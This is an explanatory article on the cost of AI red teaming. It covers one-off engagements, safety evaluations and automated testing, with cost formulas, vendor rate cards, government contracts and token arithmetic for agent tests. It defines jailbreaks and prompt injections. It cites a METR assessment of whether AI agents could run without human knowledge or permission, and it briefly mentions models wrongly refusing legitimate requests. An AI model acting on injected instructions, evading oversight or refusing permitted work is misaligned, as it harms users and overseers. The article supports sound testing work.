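# The cost of AI red teaming: one-off engagements, full safety evaluations and continuous automated testing

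## What does a red-teaming budget pay for?

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures before others do. The name comes from military strategy, where a "red" team challenged the plans of a defending force, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Red Teaming*. Computer security specialists adopted the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers took it from them. The definition most people now cite comes from a glossary of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which describes a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws, unforeseen behavior and risks of misuse. A shorter glossary entry, NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, adds that the work often happens in a controlled environment and together with the system's developers.

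People in the field use the term more loosely than that. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, sent staff to the DEF CON hacker conference two years in a row. By the second visit, CSET (2024) reported, "AI red-teaming" had mostly become shorthand for testing a language model by sending it prompts. A year earlier, CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* had argued for a wider meaning, since a thief can steal a model or extract data through a plugin, much as with any other software. The chip maker NVIDIA narrows the term differently, treating red teaming as manual work in which automation is useful mainly for giving human testers ideas. A buyer comparing quotes can therefore find that one seller's "red teaming" means a week of writing prompts and another's means an attack on the servers.

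The target is the model or application under test. In a small test, a person writes the attacks and reads the replies. In a larger one, a language model called the attacker model writes and adapts the attacks, and a judge model decides whether each one succeeded. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used GLM-4.7-Flash to attack five target models and Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge the results, for 22,500 attacks in total. Companies that rent out models usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one, so each attack incurs three small charges, one each for the attacker, the target and the judge.

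The most common failures are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it is meant to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of hostile instructions placed in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. NIST calls this the indirect kind, and also recognizes a direct kind that the user types in. Judge models make mistakes about both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so somebody has to check the flagged results by hand to separate real failures from false alarms. This work, called triage, is a large part of the cost.

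### Three ways to arrange the work

A one-off engagement is a test of fixed scope and length, usually a few weeks, that ends in a report listing failures and giving some guidance on repairing them. *AI Red Teaming*, by the test vendor Evolve Security, lists the stages of the wider security assessment as scoping, testing, documentation and advice on fixes, with red teaming as the adversarial part in the middle. The findings apply to the version tested, and a new model or a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives its model) can make them out of date. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 published red-teaming efforts, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some automated runs stop after a fixed number of queries, and others stop when the results stabilize.

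A full safety evaluation is much broader, covering a model's dangerous capabilities, safeguards and behavior, and red teaming supplies only some of the evidence. For example, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, drew on tests of models that the participating companies shared, tests of public models, information from the companies, the developers' published safety documents, and a red-teaming exercise by someone embedded in a company. METR used this evidence to judge whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. The evaluation's product is that judgment rather than a list of working attacks. METR designed the assessment to cover companies rather than single models, and to be repeated periodically.

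In continuous automated testing, software attacks the system on a schedule or after every change. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026), a comparison site's list, covers sixteen tools, ten of them open source. Some can be added to the automatic checks that programmers already run whenever they change code. The tests produce a running record of the attack success rate, here the share of attempts that succeed, and an alert when a change raises it. The record covers only the attacks someone has put into the software, and the alert is of little use unless an employee has time to look at it.

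### A formula for the cost

One formula can describe all three arrangements:

C = F + H·w + N·k·(a + t + j) + V·h·w + R

C is the total cost. F is the cost of set-up, which covers the threat model (a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can reach), the test environment and the grading rules. H is the number of hours that experts spend attacking by hand, and w is the cost of an hour of their time. N is the number of test cases, and k is the number of times each one runs. Each attempt costs a for the attacker model, t for the target and j for the judge model. V is the number of flagged results, each of which takes h hours to check. R is the cost of retesting after the developer has made fixes.

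The central part of F is choosing what counts as a failure, which software cannot do. CSET made this point about the automation frameworks shown at DEF CON. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), written for the testing company Scale AI, advises clients to agree on what a violation is before testing starts. For example, writing code is among the most common legitimate uses of AI, so the line between a helpful script and a harmful one needs care, and a model that refuses a legitimate request has also failed. A definition of failure also doesn't carry over neatly from one system to the next. *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, from the analyst firm Forrester, notes that a chatbot and a drug-discovery engine may both run on generative AI but have different risk profiles.

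F also includes the instructions given to testers. Feffer and colleagues found that published instructions vary along thirteen dimensions, including length, how narrowly they name a risk, and whether they define harm. They argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, and that rewriting them adds little or nothing to computing costs. If they are right, spending a few more hours on F may improve a test more than running a few thousand more attempts.

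Testers repeat each attack k times because language models are partly random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. At the 2024 DEF CON contest, entrants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, and Forrester tells buyers to run prompts many times and report risk as a probability. If the attempts are independent and an attack works with probability p, the chance that k attempts all miss it is (1 − p)^k. For an attack that works one time in five, that chance is 80% with one attempt, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Each repeat adds to the model bill but reduces the chance of missing the attack by less than the one before.

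The terms a, t and j need not be token charges, since a tester who runs open models on rented hardware pays by the hour. *AgenticRed* (2026), a paper on software that searches for better designs of automated attack systems, gives an unusually complete account of these costs. Its attacker, target and judge each occupied a graphics processor for 120 hours. The whole search cost roughly $500 to $1,000 at 2025 cloud prices, including about $10 for queries to an outside commercial model. Because an idle rented processor costs as much as a working one, the cost of an attempt depends on how busy the tester keeps it.

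The cost of triage, V·h·w, depends partly on how weak the target is, which a buyer may not know in advance. Oathout and colleagues ran the same 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse on several models. The leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) produced a violation 44% of the time, and the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. If each prompt ran once, that is about 810 violations against fewer than 19. At fifteen minutes each and $150 an hour, checking them by hand would cost about $30,000 for the open-weight model and under $700 for either closed model. The percentages come from Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing, but the effect on the budget does not depend on their exact size.

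V counts only what the judge model flags. A judge that misses real failures lowers the bill but makes the test worse, and the total doesn't show this. The DEF CON organizers chose the expensive alternative of having a team of human judges work through the weekend to evaluate every submitted report by hand.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, which shows how each term affects the total, a company wants to test a customer-service chatbot. Set-up costs $5,000. Experts attack by hand for 40 hours at $150 an hour. Software runs 2,000 test cases five times each, for a total of 10,000 attempts at $0.02 each, including attacker, target and judge. The judge flags 100 results, which take 15 minutes each to check, and retesting costs $2,000. The last column changes only the cost of an attempt, to $2.

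| Term | Working | At $0.02 an attempt | At $2 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, F | | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expert attack, H·w | 40 hours × $150 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Model calls, N·k·(a + t + j) | 2,000 × 5 attempts | $200 | $20,000 |
| Triage, V·h·w | 100 × 0.25 hours × $150 | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| Retesting, R | | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total, C | | $16,950 | $36,750 |

At two cents an attempt, model calls are about 1% of the total, so halving the price of tokens would save this company only $100. A better judge model, or a better screen for the people doing triage, that cut each check from fifteen minutes to ten would save $1,250. At $2 an attempt, model calls make up over half the bill, and halving the token price would save more than the faster checks. Model calls equal all other costs combined at about $1.68 an attempt. Short exchanges with a chatbot cost far less than that, while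 an agent that takes many steps with tools can cost well over it.

The example also shows the difference between fixed and marginal cost. The fixed cost, here mainly set-up and the 40 expert hours, stays the same however many cases the software runs. The marginal cost is what one more case adds. In the cheap version, one more case means five more attempts, which cost ten cents in model calls. One attempt in a hundred is flagged, and each flag costs $37.50 to check, so five attempts also add an average of about $1.88 in triage. The extra case therefore costs about $1.98, nearly all of it for human time. Dividing the total by 2,000 gives $8.48 a case, but anyone who used that figure to plan a bigger test would greatly overestimate the cost of the added cases. Doubling the number of cases raises the bill by only 23% at two cents an attempt, and by 65% at $2.

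This assumes that flags keep arriving at the same rate, and they may not. If the new cases resemble the old ones, many flags will be duplicates that a checker can dismiss in a minute, but a flag from a case that tests something new could take an hour to check.

In a one-off engagement, F and H·w usually dominate. They make up 65% of the cheap version of the chatbot bill, and the seller has to repeat most of that work for the next client with a different application. A full safety evaluation also has a large F, because each kind of danger needs its own tasks, environment and grading, and often its own specialists. Model calls can become a major cost too, since many of the tests give the model tools and let it work for a long time. With continuous testing, the owner pays most of F once and spreads it over many runs. The recurring costs are N·k·(a + t + j) and V·h·w. For the chatbot, each further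 run costs $200 in model calls, plus $3,750 if someone checks a hundred flags again. The tests run automatically, but the amount of human triage depends on how much of it the owner is willing to trust to software.

### Cost is not price

The formula adds up cost, meaning the resources that a test uses. Price is what a buyer pays, and the two can differ widely. Forrester, which sells guidance on choosing a vendor, tells readers to expect to pay from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the full stack, including the infrastructure and interfaces around the model. It says these prices depend on scope, scale and method. They also include the seller's margin, and the seller may or may not pass on any saving from reusing a test environment that an earlier client paid for.

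A tool's price can also be lower than the cost of using it. Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool that now belongs to OpenAI, is free up to 10,000 probes a month, according to Agent Security Index. Someone still has to write the grading rules, pay for any commercial models and check what the tool flags. A free tool would not reduce the $16,950 in the chatbot example, because the formula included no license fee. Commercial services are harder to compare because only one of the six on the site's list publishes its prices.

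Some costs, such as donated model access, rarely appear on an invoice. METR takes no payment from AI companies and runs on donated computing credits, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, so its spending doesn't cover everything its evaluations use. An evaluator without such donations would have to budget for those resources.

A budget also leaves out testers' unpaid time. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest for attacking AI models, with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). At the $150 an hour used in the chatbot example, that sum would pay for 2,000 hours. Entrants may well work more hours than that, but the prize money would stay the same. Feffer and colleagues found that some exercises offer fixed payment or prizes, while others appeal to people's wish to contribute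 to AI safety. Such an appeal brings the hourly rate w close to zero on the organizer's books, though testers still put in the hours.

Developers also spend staff time on giving outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company supplied the six people with equipment and workspace. Staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and read drafts. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Neither organization has put a figure on the staff hours. The hours probably come from senior people, since a junior employee could hardly decide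 which facts would help a competitor.

Red teaming can also harm the testers, which is harder to express in dollars. They spend their days pretending to be malicious and reading the model's replies, which may be racist or violent. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) calls this "interactional labor" and cites earlier research linking it to moral injury (distress at having taken part in something one believes is wrong), poorer sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance. It argues that employers have a duty to make sure the work does no lasting psychological harm. Paying for counseling or shorter shifts to meet that duty raises w, so an employer who provides neither will report a lower cost for the same test but leave its testers less protected.

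## What does a one-off engagement cost?

Most sellers of AI red teaming give a price only after talking to the client. Zealynx, which tests AI agents, and Nuvrix, which offers a two-week review through Amazon's cloud marketplace, both ask buyers to contact them for a quote. Public purchasing is a better source of prices, because some governments make their suppliers publish them.

Crown Commercial Service's *G-Cloud 14 Lots 1-3 Buyer Guide* requires the prices published in Britain's G-Cloud catalogue to be the prices buyers pay. It also bans "Price on Application" and forbids buyers to negotiate. A supplier can cut its price only by cutting it for everyone. A G-Cloud day rate is therefore better evidence of what buyers pay than a range on a seller's website, though it doesn't show how many days a job will take.

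### Published prices

One supplier's rate card from January 2026, Digital Marketplace's *G Cloud 14* (2026), lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 for an eight-hour day. In a penetration test, testers look for weaknesses in a defined system by trying to break into it. The AI version costs a third more than ordinary penetration testing, which is £1,200 a day. Conventional red teaming costs £1,800 a day and AI consultancy £2,000. A May 2024 card, apparently from the same supplier, Digital Marketplace's *G Cloud 14* (2024), had no AI line and listed ordinary testing at £1,000.

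Other suppliers charge less. Razorthorn Security offers "AI Red Teaming" on G-Cloud at £950 to £1,250 a day. Somniac Security lists £900 to £1,500 for broader AI security work, which includes keeping company data out of public chatbots. The catalogue also has software subscriptions, such as Advai's testing platform at £30,000 a month, but these are not one-off engagements.

The reseller Freeit (2026) publishes the US list prices that public bodies pay for Synack, a company whose outside researchers test clients' systems. Freeit sells Synack under Texas state purchasing agreements, according to Freeit's *DIR Contracts*. Synack's check of an AI application costs $7,700 and covers common weaknesses such as prompt injection and leaks of sensitive information. Synack recommends combining it with a broader test of the web application around the model, which costs $26,400 for the two-week version.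 Together they cost $34,100, more than four times the price of the AI check alone. The version authorized for US federal agencies costs $46,500 for both tests. An annual subscription to Synack's platform is listed separately at $60,000 for the Premium level.

Sellers' pages show little beyond their asking prices. *AI Red Teaming Cost & ROI* (Cabirou, 2026) gives a range of AU$15,000 to AU$80,000 for two to four weeks. Cabirou is chief executive of Aona AI, which sells such tests. infosecge, a small firm, advertises AI security work from $8,000. At roughly 65 US cents to the Australian dollar, Cabirou's range is about US$10,000 to US$52,000, which overlaps only the lower part of the $25,000 to $200,000 that Forrester tells buyers to expect.

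The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hired Turing Innovations for red teaming with human experts from February to May 2024. The award notice on Contracts Finder (2024), the government's register of contracts, lists two values for the job, £107,166.82 and £160,750.23, and notes a change in time and value. The larger figure is exactly one and a half times the smaller, so the department may have bought 50% more time. At £1,600 a day, the larger figure would pay for about 100 tester-days. The department held no competition, so it couldn't use a rival's quote to bring the price down. According to Find Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, only Turing Innovations could supply the service, "owing to technical reasons".

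Other British awards were larger, but they bought research more than tests of a finished product:

- Contracts Finder records £293,151 for twelve weeks of cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice.
- The AI company Faculty received a contract worth £298,630, according to Contracts Finder, to map how attackers might approach selected closed models and what safeguards stood in the way. It ran for under five months.
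- Faculty also won £1,054,475 for three months of research on several subjects, jailbreaks among them, as Contracts Finder shows.
- Gray Swan's award was £440,000, according to Stotles' *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement*, for building new tests of models' hacking skills and of agents' safeguards.

These figures are a poor basis for a company's budget to test one chatbot, because much of the money paid for methods and test suites that the government could reuse.

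### Comparison with conventional security testing

The security firm TrustedSec, which sells conventional red teaming, publishes a price guide called *Red Team Assessment Pricing*, based on market data from early 2025. It lists $40,000 to $80,000 as the typical price for a company of 100 to 1,000 employees. A focused exercise of two to four weeks costs $40,000 to $65,000, and a six-to-eight-week simulation of a patient, well-funded attacker can cost more than $100,000. A penetration test costs $10,000 to $30,000 and takes one or two weeks.

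Cabirou's range for AI red teaming starts at the price of a cheap penetration test and ends in the lower part of TrustedSec's red-team range. Despite their name, most AI red-team engagements are closer to penetration tests, because they examine one named application with the client's full knowledge. A conventional red team tries to reach a valuable target without warning the defenders, to test whether the client's staff and alarms would notice. The client should therefore compare the price of an AI engagement with that of a penetration test too, and ask what the extra money buys.

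Some of the cost covers repeated attempts, which are necessary because a model's responses are partly random. A conventional security tester has to exploit a flaw only once, and Forrester calls repeated testing a departure from the old "found it, fix it" mentality. If an attack works in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). Thirty successes in a hundred attempts narrow that range to between 21% and 40%. Software can make a hundred short attempts for a couple of dollars, but a person who spends two minutes on each needs more than three hours.

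Repetition matters even more in the retest. If the attack fails ten times out of ten after the developer's fix, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the same level of confidence. A hundred failures in a hundred attempts lower that limit to 3%. Trying each old attack only once or twice, as would be reasonable when rechecking an unlocked door, therefore gives very little evidence that an AI system has been fixed.

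The client also pays for people to judge the model's replies. People can disagree about whether an answer on medication was dangerous or a joke was abusive, whereas it is clear whether a tester got into a database. Someone has to write the rule and apply it to borderline replies, and some replies need a pharmacist or a native speaker to assess them. A security firm's rate card may not include these specialists, so the firm either hires them for the job or does without.

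### A quote from the bottom up

A fixed price is usually a number of days multiplied by a rate. One supplier of general security risk assessments does the sum in public: Digital Marketplace's *G-Cloud 15 Pricing* (2026) shows £975 a day, £4,875 for a small job of five days and £19,500 for a large one of twenty. The same method gives a quote for an AI engagement:

Price = testers × days × day rate + reporting + retest

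An example engagement tests one English-language customer-service chatbot that accepts only text and whose only tool is a search of the company's help pages. Two testers work for ten days each, including planning and triage. The report takes three more days and the retest two. The £1,600 day rate comes from a published source, but the numbers of days are assumptions.

| Item | Tester-days | Price at £1,600 a day |
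|---|---|---|
| Planning, attack and triage | 2 × 10 = 20 | £32,000 |
| Reporting | 3 | £4,800 |
| Retest | 2 | £3,200 |
| Total | 25 | £40,000 |

At the assumed exchange rates, £40,000 is the top of Cabirou's range. The same 25 days at Razorthorn's lowest rate would cost £23,750, almost exactly the middle of that range. The table omits token charges because they would be small for a chatbot like this. They may also be charged to the client's own account, which is presumably why Schellman, an auditing firm that sells AI red teaming, includes a question about token use in its FAQ.

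The next table changes one feature of the job at a time. The extra days are again assumptions.

| Change to the job | Change in tester-days | New total |
|---|---|---|
| A second application with its own system prompt | +20 | £72,000 |
| Two more languages | +8 | £52,800 |
| Image input as well as text | +4 | £46,400 |
| Five tools the chatbot can use | +10 | £56,000 |
| Access to source code and system prompt | −2 | £36,800 |
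| Access to the model's internals | +8 | £52,800 |
| A fuller report for regulators and the board | +3 | £44,800 |

A second application costs nearly as much to test as the first because little of the work carries over. Bridewell's *AI/LLM Penetration Testing Service* argues that each language model needs its own approach because companies deploy them differently. Bridewell sells these tests, but its argument is sound where the prompts and data differ. *LLM Penetration Test*, a small firm's offer of a five-day test, counts two features of one product as two applications if they have different system prompts and tools. The firm offers to test two applications at the same time with two researchers, or one after the other. Testing a second way into the same system is cheaper. In Freeit's price list, a two-week test of a mobile app costs $26,400 alone and $8,800 as an add-on.

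Languages and input types are harder to price from public evidence because neither Freeit's list nor the British rate cards price them separately. The table's figures are based on a fluent tester repeating the most serious attacks in each language and reading the replies. Repeating the whole test would cost far more. Two applications in three languages, each with text and images, make twelve combinations. No one will buy a full engagement for each, so testers sample them, and their report should list the combinations they skipped.

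Each tool gives an attacker something new to misuse, and the tools can also interact. Zealynx bases its quotes on the number of tools, agents and servers and the depth of the test. Ten extra days for five tools is modest if any of them can send money or delete files.

Access to the source code and system prompt can lower the price, because testers don't have to spend days working out how the application works from the outside. A client may still refuse, to protect secrets or to see how far a real outsider would get. Access to the model's parameters and intermediate calculations usually adds work, because it allows kinds of attack that an outsider can't attempt directly, and these need different skills and rented computing power. Most buyers can't grant this access because they rent a closed model.

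Reporting is the cheapest item to expand. Freeit lists a report for non-technical readers for $1,430 and a researcher's written view of the client's overall security for $5,500. TrustedSec finds that heavily regulated industries often pay 15% to 25% more for conventional red teaming because it has to cover more compliance requirements and produce more documentation. If the same premium applies to AI red teaming, a bank would pay £46,000 to £50,000 for the £40,000 job.

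With all seven changes, the job takes 76 days and costs £121,600, about three times the starting price, though a buyer might still describe it as "red teaming our chatbot".

### Why similar quotes differ severalfold

Differences in the day rate account for part of the spread. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Price List 8010B Cybersecurity Professional Services* gives the maximum hourly rates that approved suppliers may charge public bodies. For conventional penetration testing, the maximum is $385 to $440 for Accenture, depending on the client's size, and $180 for Arthur J. Gallagher. Two hundred hours, the length of the £40,000 job, would cost a small public body up to $88,000 from Accenture and $36,000 from Gallagher. At those rates, a four-week job from Accenture would cost nearly five times as much as a two-week job from Gallagher. Cabirou's price range is about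 as wide, but he attributes it to scope, the complexity of the model and the number of kinds of attack.

Quotes under the same heading can also cover different work. KoreLogic's AI security category includes a review of a company's whole AI architecture, a penetration test of an application that contains a model, and a test of autonomous agents. The architecture review might not involve any attacks on a model.

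A low price usually means fewer days. At £1,600 a day, infosecge's $8,000 starting price would buy just under four days, barely enough to plan a test, run some standard attacks and write up the results. The five-day *LLM Penetration Test* excludes infrastructure, the network and any second application, which is reasonable for a small job as long as the client knows about the exclusions. Forrester warns that the infrastructure and interfaces around a model often go untested because of cost, although attackers still target them.

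Sellers can also easily leave out triage and retesting, because the client won't notice until the report arrives. Nuvrix advertises "6 findings that matter, not 40 that don't" and includes the checking in its service. A cheaper seller could hand over all 40 findings and leave the client's engineers to identify the six that matter. At 15 minutes each, the checking would take ten hours, or £2,000 of a tester's time at the £1,600 day rate. The client's staff also have to scope the work, answer questions and fix any problems found, and no quote includes their time.

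### How soon the report goes stale

A change in the application's data or tools can make a report out of date, just as a new model or system prompt can. Adversa AI's *Red teaming agentic AI* points out that any such change can create weaknesses that did not exist a week before. Adversa has an interest in saying so because it sells continuous testing, and it gives no measurement of how quickly findings lose their value, but the problem is real. TrustedSec puts the conventional retest four to eight weeks after the first assessment, and by then a company that rents its model may have moved to a newer one. If an attack fails in the retest, the client can't easily tell whether the repair or the new model stopped it.

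The value of a one-off test depends heavily on how long its report stays current. If nothing changes for a year, the £40,000 test costs about £110 per day of use. If the company replaces the model after six weeks, it costs about £950 per day. That overstates the loss, because a flaw in how the application handles permissions will probably survive a change of model, although a finding about one particular phrasing may not. Cabirou advises retesting after a major model update, after fine-tuning (further training on the company's own examples), and whenever the system gains tools or access to data, with a yearly test for anything in production. Clients don't have to buy the full engagement each time. Freeit lists a check for weaknesses introduced by an update at $2,750, about a tenth of the price of the two-week web test, although the check isn't specific to AI.

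Sellers of one-off engagements can reply that many clients need an answer about one version on one date. Nuvrix pitches its review at teams deciding whether to launch a product. A buyer comparing two AI products has to choose between the versions on offer. An auditor wants independent evidence, and AlderAI's *LLM Red-Team Sprint* promises two weeks of testing to prepare for the robustness and cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act. Adversa largely agrees, against its own commercial interest. It recommends manual outside testing for companies with few AI systems and infrequent releases, and for review before a launch.

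The reply is strongest when the client freezes the system before testing starts. Teams often rewrite prompts until the day before launch, so the report covers a version that no customer will use. Audits have a different weakness, because the client both pays for the test and chooses its scope. A clean report means little unless the auditor has checked which applications, languages and tools the client let the testers attack.

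## Why do multi-turn and agentic tests cost more than single prompts?

Token charges cover the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. The model does not store earlier messages between calls, so the software resends the whole conversation with each new message. A multi-turn test, in which the attack unfolds over several exchanges, therefore costs more than the same number of separate prompts, and the gap widens as the conversation gets longer.

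If each turn adds m tokens, the model reads m tokens on the first turn, 2m on the second and n·m on turn n. The total input is

m·(1 + 2 + … + n) = m·n(n + 1)/2

which is (n + 1)/2 times as much as n separate prompts need. The table assumes 1,000 tokens a turn and takes its prices from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the company's most capable models. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million for input that the provider has stored from an earlier call.

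| | 10 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 10,000 tokens, $0.08 | 100,000 tokens, $0.80 |
| One conversation, nothing stored | 55,000 tokens, $0.44 | 5.05 million tokens, $40.40 |
| One conversation, history stored | 55,000 tokens, $0.09 | 5.05 million tokens, $1.79 |

The model's replies cost more, at $40 per million tokens. If the model writes a fifth of the new text, its replies raise the cost of the 100-turn conversation by up to 80 cents.

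An agentic evaluation tests a model that takes many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. As in a multi-turn chat, the software resends the history at each step, but the history grows faster because it includes every web page the agent opens and every error message it gets. The software also resends the system prompt and tool descriptions each time. If these take up 10,000 tokens, sending them 100 times adds another million tokens.

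An attacker model also has to reprocess the conversation at each turn, so its cost grows in the same way as the target's. The judge's cost depends on how often it runs. A judge that runs once, at the end of the 100-turn conversation, processes 100,000 tokens. If it runs on the whole transcript so far after each turn, so that the test can stop as soon as an attack works, it processes 5.05 million.

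### What caching changes

The low figures in the last row of the table come from prompt caching, in which the provider stores its computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of cached input at roughly a tenth of the standard price. Some discounts are now much larger. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut its charge for reusing text by 75%, and Fable 5.2's cached price is a fortieth of its normal price.

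Caching lowers the price of most tokens, but the number of tokens still grows with the square of the number of turns. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, the cached history costs more in total than the new text once a conversation passes 21 turns. If they cost a fortieth as much, that happens after 81 turns.

Storing the text can also cost extra. On its rate card for the earlier 5.1 models, Anthropic charges 25% more than the base input price to store text for five minutes, and twice the base price for an hour. The five-minute cache may expire if a human tester spends ten minutes thinking about the next message, whereas attack software replies within seconds.

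Lumer, Nizar and colleagues measured how much caching saved in more than 500 sessions with agents that searched the web to answer research questions (*Don't Break the Cache*, 2026). With the best setting for each model, caching cut the cost by 41% to 80%. Most of the saving came from a 10,000-token system prompt, so the saving could be different in a test with short instructions and a long conversation.

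Caching can greatly reduce the cost of a large test. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports on its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that running the model through nine evaluations took 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. At list prices, the input would cost about $226,000 without caching and $5,700 if all of it came from the cache. The output would cost $11,000 either way.

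Caching also fails easily, usually without an error message. Zhang and colleagues studied 120 caching faults in ten popular open-source agents, and 108 showed up only as higher costs and slower replies. One typical mistake is to put the exact time at the start of the system prompt, which changes the opening tokens on every call. In one agent, rebuilding the system prompt each turn raised costs by about 75%. Before paying for thousands of attempts, testers can catch these faults by checking how much of the input in a trial run came from the cache.

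### What thousands of agent runs cost

The best public cost figures come from tests of ordinary work rather than attacks. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They paid about $40,000 for 21,730 rollouts (complete attempts by an agent at one task), or about $1.84 each. That is slightly above $1.68, the price at which model calls made up half the bill in the chatbot example. A red team would also have to pay for an attacker model.

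Costs vary widely around the average. A run through the cheapest benchmark, which tests data analysis, cost $13 on average, and a run through the most expensive, which tests website use, cost over $450. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on the website benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on everything else. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), a reanalysis of the leaderboard's data, gives a range of $0.08 to $32 for the cost of one task on a single coding benchmark.

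Some of the extra cost comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. On the website benchmark, one scaffold with GPT-5 cost $171 and another with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the scaffold differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap in cost. A buyer who gets a quote for "testing an agent" should still ask which scaffold the tester will use, and whether the company's customers will use the same one. A cheaper scaffold may make the agent less capable, and then the test would understate the danger.

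The $40,000 covered one run of each combination. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, multiplies that by eight to estimate that eight runs of each would cost roughly $320,000. It cites a customer-service test on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. A tester with less money could repeat only the tasks with inconsistent results. For a red team, though, a single run in which the agent behaves well is especially weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can keep trying.

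### Why agent tests are hard to shrink

Testers have found ways to make static question sets, in which the model answers each question once, much cheaper to run. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, Perlitz and colleagues cut the computing for one large suite by a factor of 100 to 200 in 2023 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another group reduced a set of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because many questions are redundant. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help rank them.

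Agent tests can be shortened far less, partly because they start small. The benchmarks Ndzomga studied have between 45 and 307 tasks, and cutting a 50-task benchmark 140-fold would leave less than one task. Results also vary between runs, and a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent finds hard. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. If agents solve a task with probability p, the information it gives about their ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

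This filter removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a test 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. The Hugging Face article gives the range as 2 to 3.5 times. Running one agent through the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800, and the filter saves about $450 of that. The shorter tests preserved the rankings well. Even in a hard case, where the agents used a scaffold that was not used to choose the tasks, the best selection methods put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. These methods were much worse at predicting the actual scores.

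A red team usually needs the actual scores rather than just a ranking. A bank wants to know whether its agent can be tricked into sending money, and it can't learn that from a rank of third out of ten. The filter also drops the hardest tasks, which matter most in a test for dangerous abilities because the evaluator is looking for a model that solves something no earlier model could. Ndzomga warns against using the method for absolute claims about capability. It is better suited to comparing two versions of a product cheaply, after five to ten agents have run the full set of tasks.

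### How large a token budget?

The token budget is the most tokens an evaluation lets a model use on one attempt. A small budget saves money, but the model may run out of tokens on a task it could have finished.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tests with much larger limits than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method, in which the software replaces older parts of the history with a summary. This stops the history from growing without limit, but the provider then has to cache the new summary.

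About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's average cost ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. These costs add up across tasks, attempts and models. One of AISI's hacking suites has 71 tasks, so at $10 an attempt, five attempts at each would cost about $3,550 per model, and testing ten models would cost about $35,500.

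Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI cautions that it had too few attempts to estimate true success rates precisely, and that the results cover only hacking tasks.

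Irregular proposes judging budgets by cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. As the budget rises, cost per success should follow a U-shaped curve, high at first because almost every attempt fails, and high again at very large budgets because the tester pays for agents that keep working long after a fatal mistake. The next table uses a logarithmic curve fitted to AISI's two example points and assumes that every attempt uses its full budget at $0.20 per million tokens.

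| Token budget | Cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | $0.25 | 1.4% | $18.50 |
| 2 million | $0.40 | 5% | $8.00 |
| 3 million | $0.60 | 8% | $7.40 |
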